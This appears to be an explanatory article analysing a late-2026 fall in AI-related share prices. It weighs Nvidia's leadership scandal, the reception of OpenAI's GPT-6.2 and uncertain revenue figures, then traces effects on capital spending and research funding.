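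Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a woman whom US officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence. Some of the company's most advanced chips had also ended up in China. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* reported that Nvidia's shares had lost more than 30 percent since the scandal began. Reports emerged on 20 November that the US financial regulator was examining the company's accounting.

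When the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent in a day, adding nearly $1 trillion in value. His return did not change how well language models work or how many data centres anyone needs, so much of the earlier drop was evidently due to concerns about management. But the shares fell about 6 percent the next day and about 5 percent the day after. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, they fell again on 4 December after a report that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing. Huang's troubles also can't explain the drop in SanDisk's shares, which had been falling since June.

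The remaining explanation, doubt about whether the spending will pay off, fits the dates best. Investors already had this doubt in October, when they disliked Alphabet's and Amazon's results, and it applies to chip makers, data-centre builders and cloud companies alike. It could arise even while chip sales were strong. Nvidia announced strong results in the same week that its shares collapsed, and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix had easily beaten forecasts in October. Shares can fall despite strong sales because current sales reflect spending that customers have already decided on, while the share price depends on whether they will still be spending in five years.

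### Did the technology disappoint?

The best candidate for a technical disappointment in autumn 2026 is GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred an Anthropic model for coding, though he was very impressed by how GPT-6.2 operated a computer. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target. The *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources largely blamed the model for the flat sales.

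GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of those two months, so it cannot have caused October's flat sales. The AI sell-off also started six weeks before the model's release. The *Wall Street Journal*'s report did contribute to the fall on 4 December.

OpenAI's annualised revenue is an uncertain figure because the company adds up its current subscriptions and projects recent usage over a full year. Gupta, in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, reports that the company mistakenly discounted GPT-6.2 usage for most subscribers at launch, which may have held back purchases of extra credits. The "$3 billion" figure for its advertising business was extrapolated from one day, Cyber Monday, when it took in about $8 million. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual revenue near $70 billion, but OpenAI's chief financial officer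 later said it ended that month close to $50 billion. The apparent collapse in revenue between the September and November reports therefore probably never happened.

Customers who disliked GPT-6.2 could also switch to a competitor's model. Google's Neon model sold well after its release in late November, and Amazon's first open model, Ergo, was well received in its first days. In the late 1980s, a company that gave up on its expert system usually had no better AI program to buy, so the field lost that spending. In 2026, much of OpenAI's lost growth may have gone to its competitors.

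Technical disappointment played a small part and was mostly confined to one product. Disappointment about earnings may have mattered more. Investors had paid prices that assumed AI would do a large share of the world's work, and even an excellent model can earn too little to justify those prices.

### Share prices, spending and research

The fall in share prices did not immediately reduce capital spending. At the end of October, analysts projected that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. These projections came before the worst week of the fall, and companies can cancel plans. But Microsoft had just said that its spending would accelerate, and much of the money for 2026 was already committed. Investors told CNA that a significant cut by these companies would alarm them most, since Oxford Economics credited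 AI with about a third of recent US economic growth.

The change affected weaker companies sooner. Borrowing costs soared for firms like CoreWeave that rent out chips. OpenAI reduced its latest funding round from about $30 billion to about $20 billion and lowered the valuation it was asking for, but still struggled to find enough investors. Falling share prices directly make it harder to raise money. A company whose share price halves has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business.

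Research funding is harder to track because companies seldom separate AI research from their other research and development. At the leading laboratories, it comes largely from the same money that funds the rest of the company. Anthropic listed computing, infrastructure and staff among the uses for the roughly $105 billion it expected from its two share sales, and it will have that money even if its shares later fall. University research depends more on governments, whose science budgets aren't tied to Nvidia's share price, although a recession would affect both.

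A long fall in share prices could still affect AI laboratories. Many AI researchers receive part of their pay in shares, and experiments on large models depend on funding for data centres. Google could keep funding research from its advertising revenue for years, but OpenAI would have to cut back much sooner if investors stopped covering its losses.
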